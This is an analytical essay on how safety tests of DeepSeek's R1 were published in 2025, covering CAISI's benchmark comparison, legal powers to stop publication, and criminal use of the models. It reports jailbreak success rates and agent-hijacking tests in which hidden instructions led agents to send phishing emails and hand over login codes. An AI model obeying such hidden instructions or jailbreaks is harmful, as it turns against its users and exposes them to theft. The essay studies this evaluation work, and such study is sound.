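Both institutes were also changing at the time. Donald Trump took office on the day DeepSeek released R1 and immediately revoked the executive order on AI under which the American institute had done much of its work. Its director left in early February. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February and said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. These changes might explain the American institute's silence, but they fit the British case less well, because the British institute's new focus matched the claims people were making about R1.

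The institutes could work quickly when a developer cooperated. They had published their joint tests of o1 about two weeks after OpenAI released the full version.

### The CAISI evaluation

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST's press release for the report, 13 of the benchmarks measured performance in areas such as software engineering and hacking. CAISI also tested whether the models resisted attacks and whether they repeated Chinese government narratives.

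The table combines the figures in the press release with details of the report given in Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals* (2025) and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

| Test | DeepSeek | American models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | NIST |
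| Hijacked agent tried to steal two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% | Ticong |
| Hijacked agent sent phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | None, for the leading model | Daily Security Review |
| Hacking exercises solved (Cybench) | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) | Ticong |
| Software problems solved (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 63% to 67% | Ticong |
| Misleading Party narratives, questions in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2% to 3% | Ticong |
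| Misleading Party narratives, questions in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2% to 3% | Ticong |

The jailbreak result supports what private testers had said since January, and CAISI got it from the model it considered DeepSeek's most secure. Ticong reported rates of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. These ranges fit the press release if DeepSeek's higher rates came from its other two models, but they might instead cover different kinds of request.

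However, the 94% depends on the jailbreak. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had got less than half that rate from the same model with its own set of jailbreaks. CAISI's use of a well-known technique probably also lowered the American models' rate, because developers can train a model to resist a published jailbreak, as OpenAI had done with one of the old ones that KELA used. The 8% is therefore good evidence that American companies kept up with public attacks, but weaker evidence of how their models would respond to a new one.

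The comparison has the same weakness as several earlier ones. According to Ticong, CAISI ran the models from locally held weights instead of using their makers' services. That must be true of the DeepSeek models, but it cannot be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic have never released the weights. CAISI therefore compared DeepSeek models without filters to American services that may have had them. Its figure fairly measures what people get when they download the model, but it does not describe DeepSeek's chatbot, which had a filter and was the product that most governments had restricted.

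The American model gpt-oss would be a better comparison, since anyone can download it too. The press release gives only an average for the American models and doesn't name them, so readers can't tell from it how gpt-oss did by itself.

CAISI's tests of agent hijacking went beyond what the early testers had tried. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as an email account, to carry out a task. To hijack one, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, and the agent follows it instead of its user's instructions. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. On average, agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions as those based on the American models.

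The ratio for jailbreaks is also about 12 (94 divided by 8), but this is a coincidence. In a jailbreak the user tries to misuse the model, whereas in a hijacking the user is the victim. Weak resistance to hijacking is a problem for any company that builds an agent on DeepSeek's models, even one that runs them on its own servers and sends no data to China.

CAISI also tested the models' political answers, using 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, an Israeli security news site. According to the press release's headline, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. By Ticong's figures, V3.1's rate was about twice the American models' rate in English and about five times their rate in Chinese, so the headline overstates the difference for English-speaking users.

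OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model at a similar level of performance, as Axios reported in *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* misreported this as DeepSeek costing 35% more. If GPT-5-mini does for 65 cents what costs a dollar with DeepSeek, DeepSeek is about 54% more expensive.

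The press release mentions no test on biological or chemical weapons. CAISI measured one dangerous capability, hacking, and DeepSeek's best model did much worse than GPT-5. Eight months after Dario Amodei's remarks about bioweapons, the public still had no government figure to check them against.

### What CAISI published and how the government presented it

CAISI published a full report with its scores and a description of its methods. A later post by NIST (2025) refers readers to the report's section on how CAISI measured censorship. CAISI did not release the contents of its private benchmarks, which it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Keeping them private stops developers from gaming them, as Clark had argued, but outsiders can then repeat only part of the evaluation.

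The publication was a policy decision made above CAISI. The White House had issued *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. According to NIST, the plan directs CAISI to research and publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and any security weaknesses or foreign influence that come with them. The plan's own wording leaves more room for judgement, because it calls for publication "as appropriate" and does so in connection with Communist Party talking points and censorship. The instruction to publish about Chinese models therefore did not require CAISI to release a finding on weapons.

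Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, called the report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". He also said DeepSeek's weakness showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI was much more careful than Lutnick. MeriTalk quoted CAISI as saying that including models in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". CAISI also called the results preliminary and acknowledged that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". These caveats contradict Lutnick's claim of dominance, but the results do support the narrower claim that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark CAISI used.

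The press release also contains evidence that many developers did not share Lutnick's opinion of the company. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, to about eleven times their earlier level. Ticong added that in its first four weeks V3.1 received 97.5 million queries through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model used for comparison.

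### Criticism of the evaluation

The most detailed attack on the evaluation came from Eric Hartford, a developer who makes "uncensored" versions of models, which are trained not to refuse requests. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the report a political hit piece and accused NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running its weights at home, which does not.

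Hartford is right about the data and that CAISI's report offers no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors. But he was answering claims that had spread online, and the press release contains no such accusation. Running the model at home also doesn't prevent hijacking, because an agent on a private server can still follow an instruction hidden in an email.

Hartford's complaints about missing comparisons are stronger. He argued that CAISI should have included other open models, such as Llama, because they generally have fewer protections than closed ones. Cisco's January test supports his argument, since Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly as R1. But he didn't mention when making this argument that CAISI had tested gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. Elsewhere in the post he dismissed that model as "hilariously easy to jailbreak", without giving figures.

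He also wanted CAISI to test older American models, going back to GPT-3 from 2020, but those results would be of little use to a developer choosing a model in 2025. Comparing the original R1 with the American models of January 2025 would have been more useful, because GPT-5 came out almost seven months after R1 and its makers had that much longer to strengthen it. V3.1 is a fairer match for GPT-5, since both came out in the same month.

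Hartford objected that nobody can reproduce the private benchmarks. That is a reasonable objection, but it does not apply to the jailbreak tests. According to Ticong, those prompts were public, so anyone with a suitable server can try them on R1-0528. Hartford also complained that CAISI tested models for Chinese bias and not for American bias. This is a fair criticism, because the report treats political slant as a risk to users in general, although the government had asked only about Chinese bias.

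Some of Hartford's other points are careless. He said CAISI had claimed that DeepSeek cost more per token, the unit in which companies bill for text, and complained that CAISI gave no method. CAISI had compared the cost of reaching a similar level of performance, which depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price of each. He also got R1's licence wrong. He admitted that he makes uncensored models, so he has a stake in the idea that easily jailbroken models are harmless, just as Lutnick had a stake in the idea that American models are better.

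### Eight months against one week

CAISI published its results 253 days after DeepSeek released R1, whereas KELA published its blog post after seven days. CAISI did far more work, running seven models through 19 benchmarks, and as a government agency it had to be able to defend the results.

But the size of the work explains only a small part of the delay. CAISI published 40 days after DeepSeek released V3.1 on 21 August, and less than ten weeks after the White House plan of 23 July. R1 had already been out for six months when the plan was published. CAISI could have downloaded R1 without the plan, so the most likely explanation is that testing Chinese models and publishing the results had not been a priority before the summer, although CAISI may also have run private tests that it never published.

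The delay made the evaluation less useful to people making decisions about R1. Companies were already adding the model to their products in January and February, when most of the available evidence came from firms selling protection against it. By the time CAISI published its figures, DeepSeek had replaced the original R1 twice. A short official result in February, even one limited to a few public benchmarks, would have given those companies better evidence than Enkrypt AI's press release.

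Government bans came quickly because they required little evidence. A privacy regulator could act after reading DeepSeek's privacy policy, and a security department could act because of where the company was based and stored its data.

### Taiwan's review of Chinese apps

Taiwan's National Security Bureau, its main intelligence agency, published a review on 16 November 2025, 300 days after R1's release. Working with two law-enforcement agencies, the bureau examined five Chinese chatbots: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao. The review covered the apps as software and, separately, what they wrote.

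The bureau checked the apps against 15 indicators, including excessive permissions, data sharing and the collection of biometric data. Tongyi failed 11 of them, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight. DeepSeek's app, which governments had rushed to ban in January, had the best result of the five, although it failed more than half of the checks.

The bureau found that the chatbots' answers took pro-Beijing positions on Taiwan and avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings. It also reported that the chatbots readily produced inflammatory material and could write scripts for attacking networks and code for exploiting software flaws. This last finding brought the review closer to the private testers' work than any of the restrictions from early 2025. The bureau gave no success rates for harmful requests, so its findings don't show how often the chatbots produced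 such code or whether they did so more readily than American ones. It advised the public not to download the apps.

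## Did any authority have the legal power to stop these publications?

No government had legal power over all eight early testers in January and February 2025, and it is doubtful that any government could have stopped even one of them from publishing. Six were in the United States, one was in Israel and one was in Spain. An authority can stop a publication only if a law covers both the information and the person who holds it, and only if it acts before the information is out. Governments could keep DeepSeek's app off their own devices, but that gave them no control over what other people wrote about the model.

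### Classified information

The main American tool is classification, in which an authorised official marks information as confidential, secret or top secret and limits who may see it. The rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Under the order, an official can classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify.
2. The information belongs to the US government, is under its control or is "produced by or for" it.
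3. It falls into one of eight subject categories.
4. The official decides that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

These findings did not meet the order's ownership condition. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania took their requests from a public collection, Anthropic tested DeepSeek's model for its own purposes, and the Wall Street Journal's reporters typed requests into a public chatbot. As far as anyone knows, no American agency commissioned any of this work. An official could have argued that a finding about biological weapons met the third and fourth conditions, because weapons of mass destruction are one of the eight subjects, but meeting those two would not have been enough. The order also defines "information" as knowledge or documents that the government owns, produces or controls, so an official could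 not have avoided the ownership condition by reading that word broadly.

The order also covers some people outside government. A contractor or grantee who creates something they believe should be secret must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. American universities hold many federal grants, so an academic tester could in principle have started this process, but only by coming forward, and the ownership condition would still apply. Only federal employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees can be penalized under the order, and the penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal.

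The Espionage Act of 1917 can apply to people outside government who publish leaked documents. But courts have read it as protecting information that the government itself holds closely, and a jailbreak result from a downloaded model isn't that kind of information.

Officials also may not classify information to restrain competition or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. So even if the government had owned Cisco's results, it could not have classified them to spare Meta embarrassment over Llama's 96% attack success rate.

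One other American law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets the government order private inventors to keep their work secret, even if the government has no stake in the invention. Stony Brook University's guide for researchers, *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published*, mentions these orders. The government can issue one only after someone applies for a patent, and publishing a test result doesn't require a patent.

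### Nuclear weapons data

Information about nuclear weapons is the exception to the ownership rule. Executive Order 13526 leaves it to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and the production of the special nuclear material they need. The definition does not mention who owns the data. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

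The Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance. In 1979 the government used this power against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked the article for about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information.

If one of the testers had got R1 to produce accurate design data for a nuclear weapon, the government would have had a serious argument for stopping publication. It probably would not have mattered that the text was machine-generated. None of the eight published such data, including Enkrypt AI under its CBRN label.

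Congress has passed no "born secret" law for biological or chemical weapons. Dario Amodei's alarming claim about DeepSeek concerned biological weapons, so the strongest American secrecy law did not apply to it.

### Export controls

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern the sale of sensitive goods abroad and the transfer of "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Even an email can require a licence. But a wide exemption in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published* (as of 18 December 2024) excludes unclassified technology that someone has "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

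The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists posting on a public website as one way to publish in *§ 734.7 Published*. Under the same section, authors need no licence to send a manuscript to journal editors, reviewers or conference organisers, in the United States or abroad, if they intend to make it public. The neighbouring section in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) also exempts the results of fundamental research that researchers intend to publish.

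This exemption covered every American publisher on the list. Most didn't need it, because an attack success rate is not information about how to make anything. It would have mattered only if a published model answer contained real technical detail about something on the control list, such as a dangerous pathogen.

Oddly, the exemption can make it legally easier to publish a dangerous answer than to report it privately to DeepSeek, the one company that could change its filter. If an American tester had obtained an answer with new detail about a listed pathogen, sending it privately to DeepSeek in Hangzhou would have been an export to China and might have needed a licence, but posting the same text on a public website would not have needed one.

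Officials can narrow the exemption, which excludes some encryption software and, since 2020, files that a computer-controlled machine can use to make a gun. The bureau could write a similar exception for pathogens or jailbreaks, but it had not done so by January 2025, and a new rule would take much longer than the week in which most of the testers published.

The State Department has separate rules for military technology that are stricter on publishers. In 2013 it told the company Defense Distributed to take its gun blueprints off the internet because posting them might need a licence. The case was settled in 2018 without a final ruling on whether the government can require permission for a first publication. The military list includes biological agents modified to cause more casualties, so officials could have tried the same argument against a tester who posted such material. The argument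 would have been weak against Enkrypt's textbook chemistry.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

One week before DeepSeek released R1, the US government announced its first export controls on AI model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule covered some weights made outside the United States if the developer had used advanced chips that depended on American technology. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips, so being made in China did not automatically put them outside the rule.

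R1 fell outside the rule for other reasons:

- **Open weights.** The bureau exempted any model whose weights were widely available. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised that the rule would not "in any way inhibit the publication of model weights" for such models.
- **Training computation.** DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, the model that shares R1's base. Even at the chips' theoretical top speed, that is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. R1's extra training added little.
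- **Timing.** The rule took effect on 13 January, but FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a copy of the official text, shows that exporters did not have to comply until 15 May.

The rule also applied to model weights, not to reports about them. If DeepSeek had kept R1 closed and used five times as much computing power to train it, the rule could have restricted who received the weights, but Cisco could still have published its chart.

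Besides open-weight models such as R1, the bureau exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they had passed the 10²⁶ threshold. Each strong free release therefore reduced the number of closed models under control. The officials who wrote the rule cited a US intelligence assessment that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, but they evidently thought that controls on freely available weights would not work or would have too many drawbacks.

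The rule never came into operation. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the new administration was rescinding it. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Commerce Department explained that it had only begun the rescission and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. *BIS Export Controls* (2026), a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, found that by mid-2026 the government still had not formally withdrawn the rule and was not enforcing it.

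### Court orders against publication

Even without a suitable regulation, an American official could have asked a judge to forbid a particular article. The First Amendment makes such orders, known as prior restraints, extremely hard to get. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a government history of the Vietnam War. The history was classified, but the government still lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart, one of the six, would have allowed an order only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

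The R1 publications did not come close to meeting that standard. Even Amodei, who made the most serious claim, did not think current models were dangerous yet. To stop Cisco from publishing, the government would have had to explain how a bar chart could cause immediate and irreparable harm when anyone could get the files behind it for free.

Even a very fast court would have been too slow to stop most of these publications. The Pentagon Papers case took only 17 days from the first newspaper article to the Supreme Court's decision, but seven of the eight testers published within 17 days of R1's release. None of them had announced a date in advance, so the government would have had nothing to ask a judge to block.

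Congress can pass laws that punish some publications afterwards. Federal law makes it a crime to distribute instructions for a weapon of mass destruction if the distributor intends them to be used in a violent crime, or knows that a particular recipient intends to use them that way. A company that prints a sample answer to advertise its security product has a different intention, even if printing it was careless.

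### The publishers in Israel and Spain

KELA is based in Israel, where the government has unusually direct power over the press. A military censor can forbid the publication of security material under emergency regulations issued in 1945, under British rule. In 1989 Israel's Supreme Court limited the censor to cases where serious harm to state security is nearly certain. KELA's report seems very unlikely to meet that test. It also concerned a Chinese chatbot, while the censor deals with Israeli military and intelligence secrets.

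The Spanish team worked under European Union law, and Article 78 of the EU's AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality. According to *Article 78 Confidentiality*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, the duty binds the European Commission, national market regulators, the bodies that certify AI products, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". They must respect the confidentiality of what they learn in carrying out their tasks. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the same group as the parties involved in applying the law.

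Arrieta and colleagues learned what they published by running a downloaded model. No regulator had given them information or a task, so they were not applying the AI Act to anyone. An expert whom the Commission hired to evaluate a model, however, would have to keep a company's trade secrets.

Article 78 did not apply at the time. The AI Act became law in August 2024 but applied in stages, and the confidentiality duty began on 2 August 2025, six months after the Spanish paper.

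The Spanish researchers did not need the AI Act's exemption for science, because the Act does not require anyone to get permission before publishing a test. The exemption would not have covered R1 anyway. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the law as amended in July 2026, still limits the exemption to AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and DeepSeek released R1 for everyone.

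### China's rules on vulnerabilities and state secrets

China has stricter rules on reporting software flaws than the United States or the EU. Three agencies issued them in July 2021, and they took effect that September. A company that makes a network product must report a security vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. Researchers generally may not publish a vulnerability before the maker has a fix, exaggerate the danger, or give undisclosed vulnerabilities to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

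This rule applies to activity inside China, and none of the eight early testers worked there. It could have applied to Chinese researchers such as Ying and colleagues, who published attack success rates for R1 and V3 from Beijing in March, but only if a jailbreak counts as a "security vulnerability" in a network product. The drafters in 2021 were thinking of flaws in code and hardware, and a jailbreak doesn't come from a faulty line of code that a programmer could correct.

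If officials did decide that jailbreaks count, a researcher in Beijing who discovered a new attack on many companies' models could report it to each of those companies, but the ban on telling foreigners would prevent the researcher from sharing it with a foreign safety institute. Waiting for a fix would also be awkward, since nobody can repair copies of R1 that people have already downloaded.

China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers matters that affect national security and interests, that officials have designated as secret through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a certain time. Chinese officials could have classified the results of their own tests and those of a state institute. But DeepSeek had released R1's weights worldwide, so officials could not limit what anyone abroad could learn by running the model.

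China controls its own internet much more tightly than these two laws suggest. Platforms there often remove posts, which may be why one WeChat translation of Amodei's interview disappeared. This control could affect what people in China read about R1, but it had no effect on readers of KELA's blog.

### Contracts

DeepSeek could have enforced a contract only against people who had agreed to one. KELA and the Wall Street Journal tested DeepSeek's own chat service, whose terms let the company close accounts. Doing so would have ended further testing but not recovered the answers the testers had already saved. DeepSeek could also have sued, but its terms placed disputes under Chinese law, and a Chinese judgment against an American newspaper would have been very hard to enforce in the United States.

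There was almost nothing to enforce against people who downloaded the weights, because the MIT licence does not restrict what testers publish. Some developers' terms forbid publishing benchmark results without permission, but DeepSeek had given up that option for the files it released.

OpenAI may have had contractual power over one of the early papers. Arrieta and colleagues had tested o3-mini through OpenAI's early-access programme and published a day before the model's public release. Such programmes often have confidentiality terms. If this one did, OpenAI could have stopped publication of the o3-mini half of the paper, but not the results for the DeepSeek model.

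### The bird flu paper of 2012

A government once made a scientist ask for permission to publish. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. He submitted a paper to the American journal *Science*. A US advisory board first recommended leaving out key details, then reversed that recommendation in March 2012.

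The Dutch government said that Fouchier still needed an export licence to send the paper abroad for publication. It relied on EU export rules, which require a licence to export technology for producing certain pathogens, including H5N1. The rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, but Dutch officials considered that neither exemption applied. Fouchier first said he would publish without a licence, then applied for one under protest. The government granted it in late April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

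Erasmus challenged the requirement in court. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, because Erasmus had already received its licence. The main legal question remains open.

The demand worked because the government knew whom to ask. A single research group at a Dutch hospital was responsible for the paper, which had not yet been published. Fouchier had described the work at a conference months earlier, and peer review gave officials plenty of time to act. The virus was on a control list, and very few laboratories could have repeated the experiment safely.

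Almost none of this was true of R1. Anyone with a list of requests and a rented server could get the main result, and no law listed "weak safeguards" as a controlled technology. The testers had no editors or peer reviewers who could delay publication. Officials in any country would have learned of each publication only after it came out.

Spain could in theory have made the same demand as the Netherlands, because the EU's current export rules have similar exemptions. Arrieta and colleagues published their models' answers, but a small distilled model answering everyday requests is very unlikely to have produced controlled technology. The demand would have been harder to make in the United States, because the EAR explicitly protect manuscripts submitted to a journal.

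The Dutch success was also limited. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist at the University of Wisconsin, had done similar work on a different H5 virus, and *Nature* published his paper in early May 2012 without needing Dutch permission. Copies of Fouchier's first version had reached *Science* and the American advisers before the dispute. The Dutch government approved the paper, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if it had refused and Fouchier had published anyway.

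### Removing one country's publishers

The table shows which of the eight publications would still have appeared if a government had held all the powers it lacked and had stopped every early tester in its territory from publishing.

| Publishers silenced | Number silenced | Number left | Earliest publication left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | KELA, 27 January |
| All in China | 0 | 8 | KELA, 27 January |
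| All in Spain | 1 | 7 | KELA, 27 January |
| All in Israel | 1 | 7 | Spanish team, HiddenLayer and Unit 42, 30 January |
| All in the United States | 6 | 2 | KELA, 27 January |
| All in the United States and Israel | 7 | 1 | Spanish team, 30 January |
| All in the United States, Israel and Spain | 8 | 0 | Papers by researchers in China, by March |

The United States could have removed three-quarters of the publications by blocking all six American publishers, but this would not have delayed the first report, which KELA published on 27 January, or the Spanish paper of 30 January. Blocking KELA, the only Israeli publisher, would have delayed the first report by three days. To keep the basic finding out of the news until March, three governments would have had to act together in the week after R1's release.

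The number of publications is a crude measure because the eight did not all report the same thing. Without the American publications, the public would not have learned of Amodei's remarks on biological weapons, Enkrypt's CBRN figures, the Journal's account of the bird flu instructions or Cisco's comparison with five rival models. KELA would still have reported that DeepSeek's chatbot gave instructions for making weapons, and the Spanish team would still have published its comparison with o3-mini. An American ban could have suppressed most of what people heard about R1 and biological weapons, at least for some weeks, but not the news that its safeguards were weak.

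The table assumes that everyone would obey the censor, so it overstates a real censor's power. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks have staff in many countries. A foreign newspaper could have reported that the US government was suppressing tests of a Chinese model, which would probably have led more people to test it.

It also assumes that nobody outside the eight would have tested R1 in their place. That is unlikely, since new testers kept appearing for months and R1 was available to all of them.

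### Eight testers and one secret

A finding is hard to keep quiet when many people can make it. Suppose each of eight testers independently has a 30% chance of publishing. The chance that all eight stay silent is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 94%.

| Chance that each tester publishes | Chance that at least one of eight publishes |
|---|---|
| 1.3% | 10% |
| 10% | 57% |
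| 20% | 83% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

To reduce the chance of any publication to 10%, each tester would have to be almost certain not to publish. If the United States stopped its six testers from publishing, but KELA and the Spanish team each had a 30% chance of publishing, the chance of at least one publication would be 51%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named a related problem the "unilateralist's curse". When any member of a group can act alone, whoever is most optimistic about acting makes the decision, even if everyone means well and most of the group thinks acting is unwise.

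The 30% is only an illustration. These eight testers are on the list because they published, so we can't tell from them how many others tested R1 and kept quiet. If 30% of testers published, eight publications would suggest about 27 testers in all, and the chance that all 27 would stay silent is less than one in 10,000.

The testers' decisions were probably not independent. They were reacting to the same news, and most of them sold similar products, so whatever made one eager to publish probably made the others eager too. A shared reason to stay silent would have had a similar effect. Six of the eight were also under the same government, so a single law could have changed six decisions at once.

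If the average chance of publishing stays at 30% but the mood of the moment affects everyone, each tester might have a 55% chance half the time and a 5% chance the other half. The chance that at least one of the eight publishes is then 99.8% in the first case and 34% in the second, which averages to 67%, compared with 94% if they choose independently. If all eight always made the same choice, the chance would be 30%.

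A shared norm could make the difference between 94% and 67%. Eight testers who had agreed beforehand never to print dangerous answers would all have withheld them without any government's help. The last week of January 2025 looks much more like the case where testers were eager to publish.

The calculation also assumes that any tester would find the same secret. That assumption fits the finding that R1 is easy to jailbreak, but it fits poorly for a specific dangerous answer, which perhaps only one of the eight would ever have obtained. In that case, only that person's decision would have mattered.

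### What a government could have kept secret

Governments had full control over their own work. If CAISI's predecessor had tested R1 in January 2025 with questions about pathogens, an official could have classified the questions and scores because the government would have produced them. The same would have been true if the government had hired a company to do the tests, since the order also covers information produced for the government. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 similarly binds civil servants and government contractors.

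Under Executive Order 13526, officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something the individual items don't. A list of textbook questions about a virus might qualify if their selection and order showed which steps in making a weapon government experts consider difficult.

Under the order, information does not automatically lose its classification when someone discloses the same thing without permission. If an agency had found in January that R1 answered weapons questions, it could have kept that result classified for years after Anthropic published a similar one. The order normally limits classification to 25 years, with exceptions for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction and for human intelligence sources.

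Tests of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge are the clearest case for government secrecy, because a tester who confirms that an answer about a warhead is right may reveal restricted data. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, tested Anthropic's Claude for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting. It could have done the same with R1 by putting a copy of the weights on a classified computer, and nobody outside would have known.

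In June 2026 Donald Trump made this kind of secrecy official policy for one subject, the hacking ability of AI models. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) tells agencies to create a classified process for measuring it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough for special treatment, and agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Developers can choose to give the government early access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

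Trump did not claim any power over publication. That part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or advance approval for releasing an AI model. Even in 2026, when models were much stronger than R1, the government asked for secrecy only for its own measurements and relied on companies' voluntary cooperation for the rest.

Secret official tests could also have limited what some private testers said, if they had agreed to take part. If officials had given Anthropic classified questions in early 2025, its staff would have had to sign nondisclosure agreements, and Amodei could not have discussed the results on a podcast. He could still have talked about questions Anthropic had written itself.

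## Did the publications do harm or good?

Since early 2025, security companies have documented criminals and state-backed hackers using DeepSeek's models, mostly to break into computers. None of their reports traces an attack to a published safety test. The benefits of publication are nearly as hard to prove, because the clearest improvements either began before the tests or had other causes.

### Four kinds of information

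A safety test can reveal four kinds of information, which differ greatly in how much they help a malicious reader.

| Information | What a malicious reader gains | Published in early 2025? | Already known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards are weak | A reason to try this model | Yes, by all eight early testers | Not for R1, but easy to discover |
| Which attack works | A method that may also work on other models | Partly | Mostly |
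| What the model answered | Anything from nothing to usable instructions | Some answers, few of them technical | Apparently, for the most part |
| Which expert questions expose dangerous knowledge | A guide to the problems that specialists consider important | No | No |

Anyone could have discovered that R1's safeguards were weak by chatting with it for a few minutes. Techopedia's journalists got past the safeguards of DeepSeek's chatbot two weeks before R1 came out. The testers added measurements and comparisons, which are more useful to a company choosing a model than to a criminal, who can just try R1.

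The attacks were mostly old. KELA reused jailbreaks from 2023, and all three of Unit 42's techniques had appeared in earlier research. Cisco came closest to something new, with a program that extended an attack its researchers had published the year before. They claimed it now worked on reasoning models too, but Cisco kept the program private and promised to discuss it in a later post. Cisco used requests that were already public and printed none of R1's answers.

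The danger of publishing a model's answers depends on what they contain. Accurate instructions for a weapon could help an attacker directly, but most harmful answers are vague or repeat what is in a textbook. Arrieta and colleagues released the largest collection, including 166 answers they had confirmed as unsafe, so that others could check their scoring. These were responses to everyday requests, and most came from a small distilled model, so they probably helped no attackers. KELA and Enkrypt AI printed harmful answers as illustrations, which is a weaker reason to publish them because a description would have served readers just as well.

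The expert questions were the most sensitive material, and they stayed private. Anthropic disclosed only that it had 24 questions on biological weaponization and how difficult they were.

### Criminal use of DeepSeek's models

One reader of Cisco's post asked how many real attacks anyone had reported, to put the test results into perspective. Some evidence came within two weeks, when Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, reported in its bulletin for the week of 10 February 2025 that criminals were manipulating DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models.

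Check Point's fuller account, *CPR Finds Threat Actors Already Leveraging DeepSeek and Qwen*, describes criminals sharing jailbreaks for DeepSeek and discussing how to use it to get past banks' anti-fraud checks. Some used DeepSeek, Qwen and ChatGPT together to improve their spam software. The only malware in these examples, a program that steals personal data, came from Qwen. Check Point wrote that the criminals had moved to the new models soon after launch, and at least one of the jailbreaks they shared dated from ChatGPT's first months, though the timing would fit their having read the January tests.

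Later reports describe more serious attacks, usually involving several companies' models:

- In October 2025, OpenAI reported that users linked to China and Russia had combined ChatGPT with other models, including DeepSeek's, for phishing and covert influence campaigns, according to GigaLaw's *Report Says Chinese, Russian Hackers Using ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025). OpenAI banned a group of accounts whose activity suited the interests of Chinese intelligence, as it described in *Cyber Operation* (2025).
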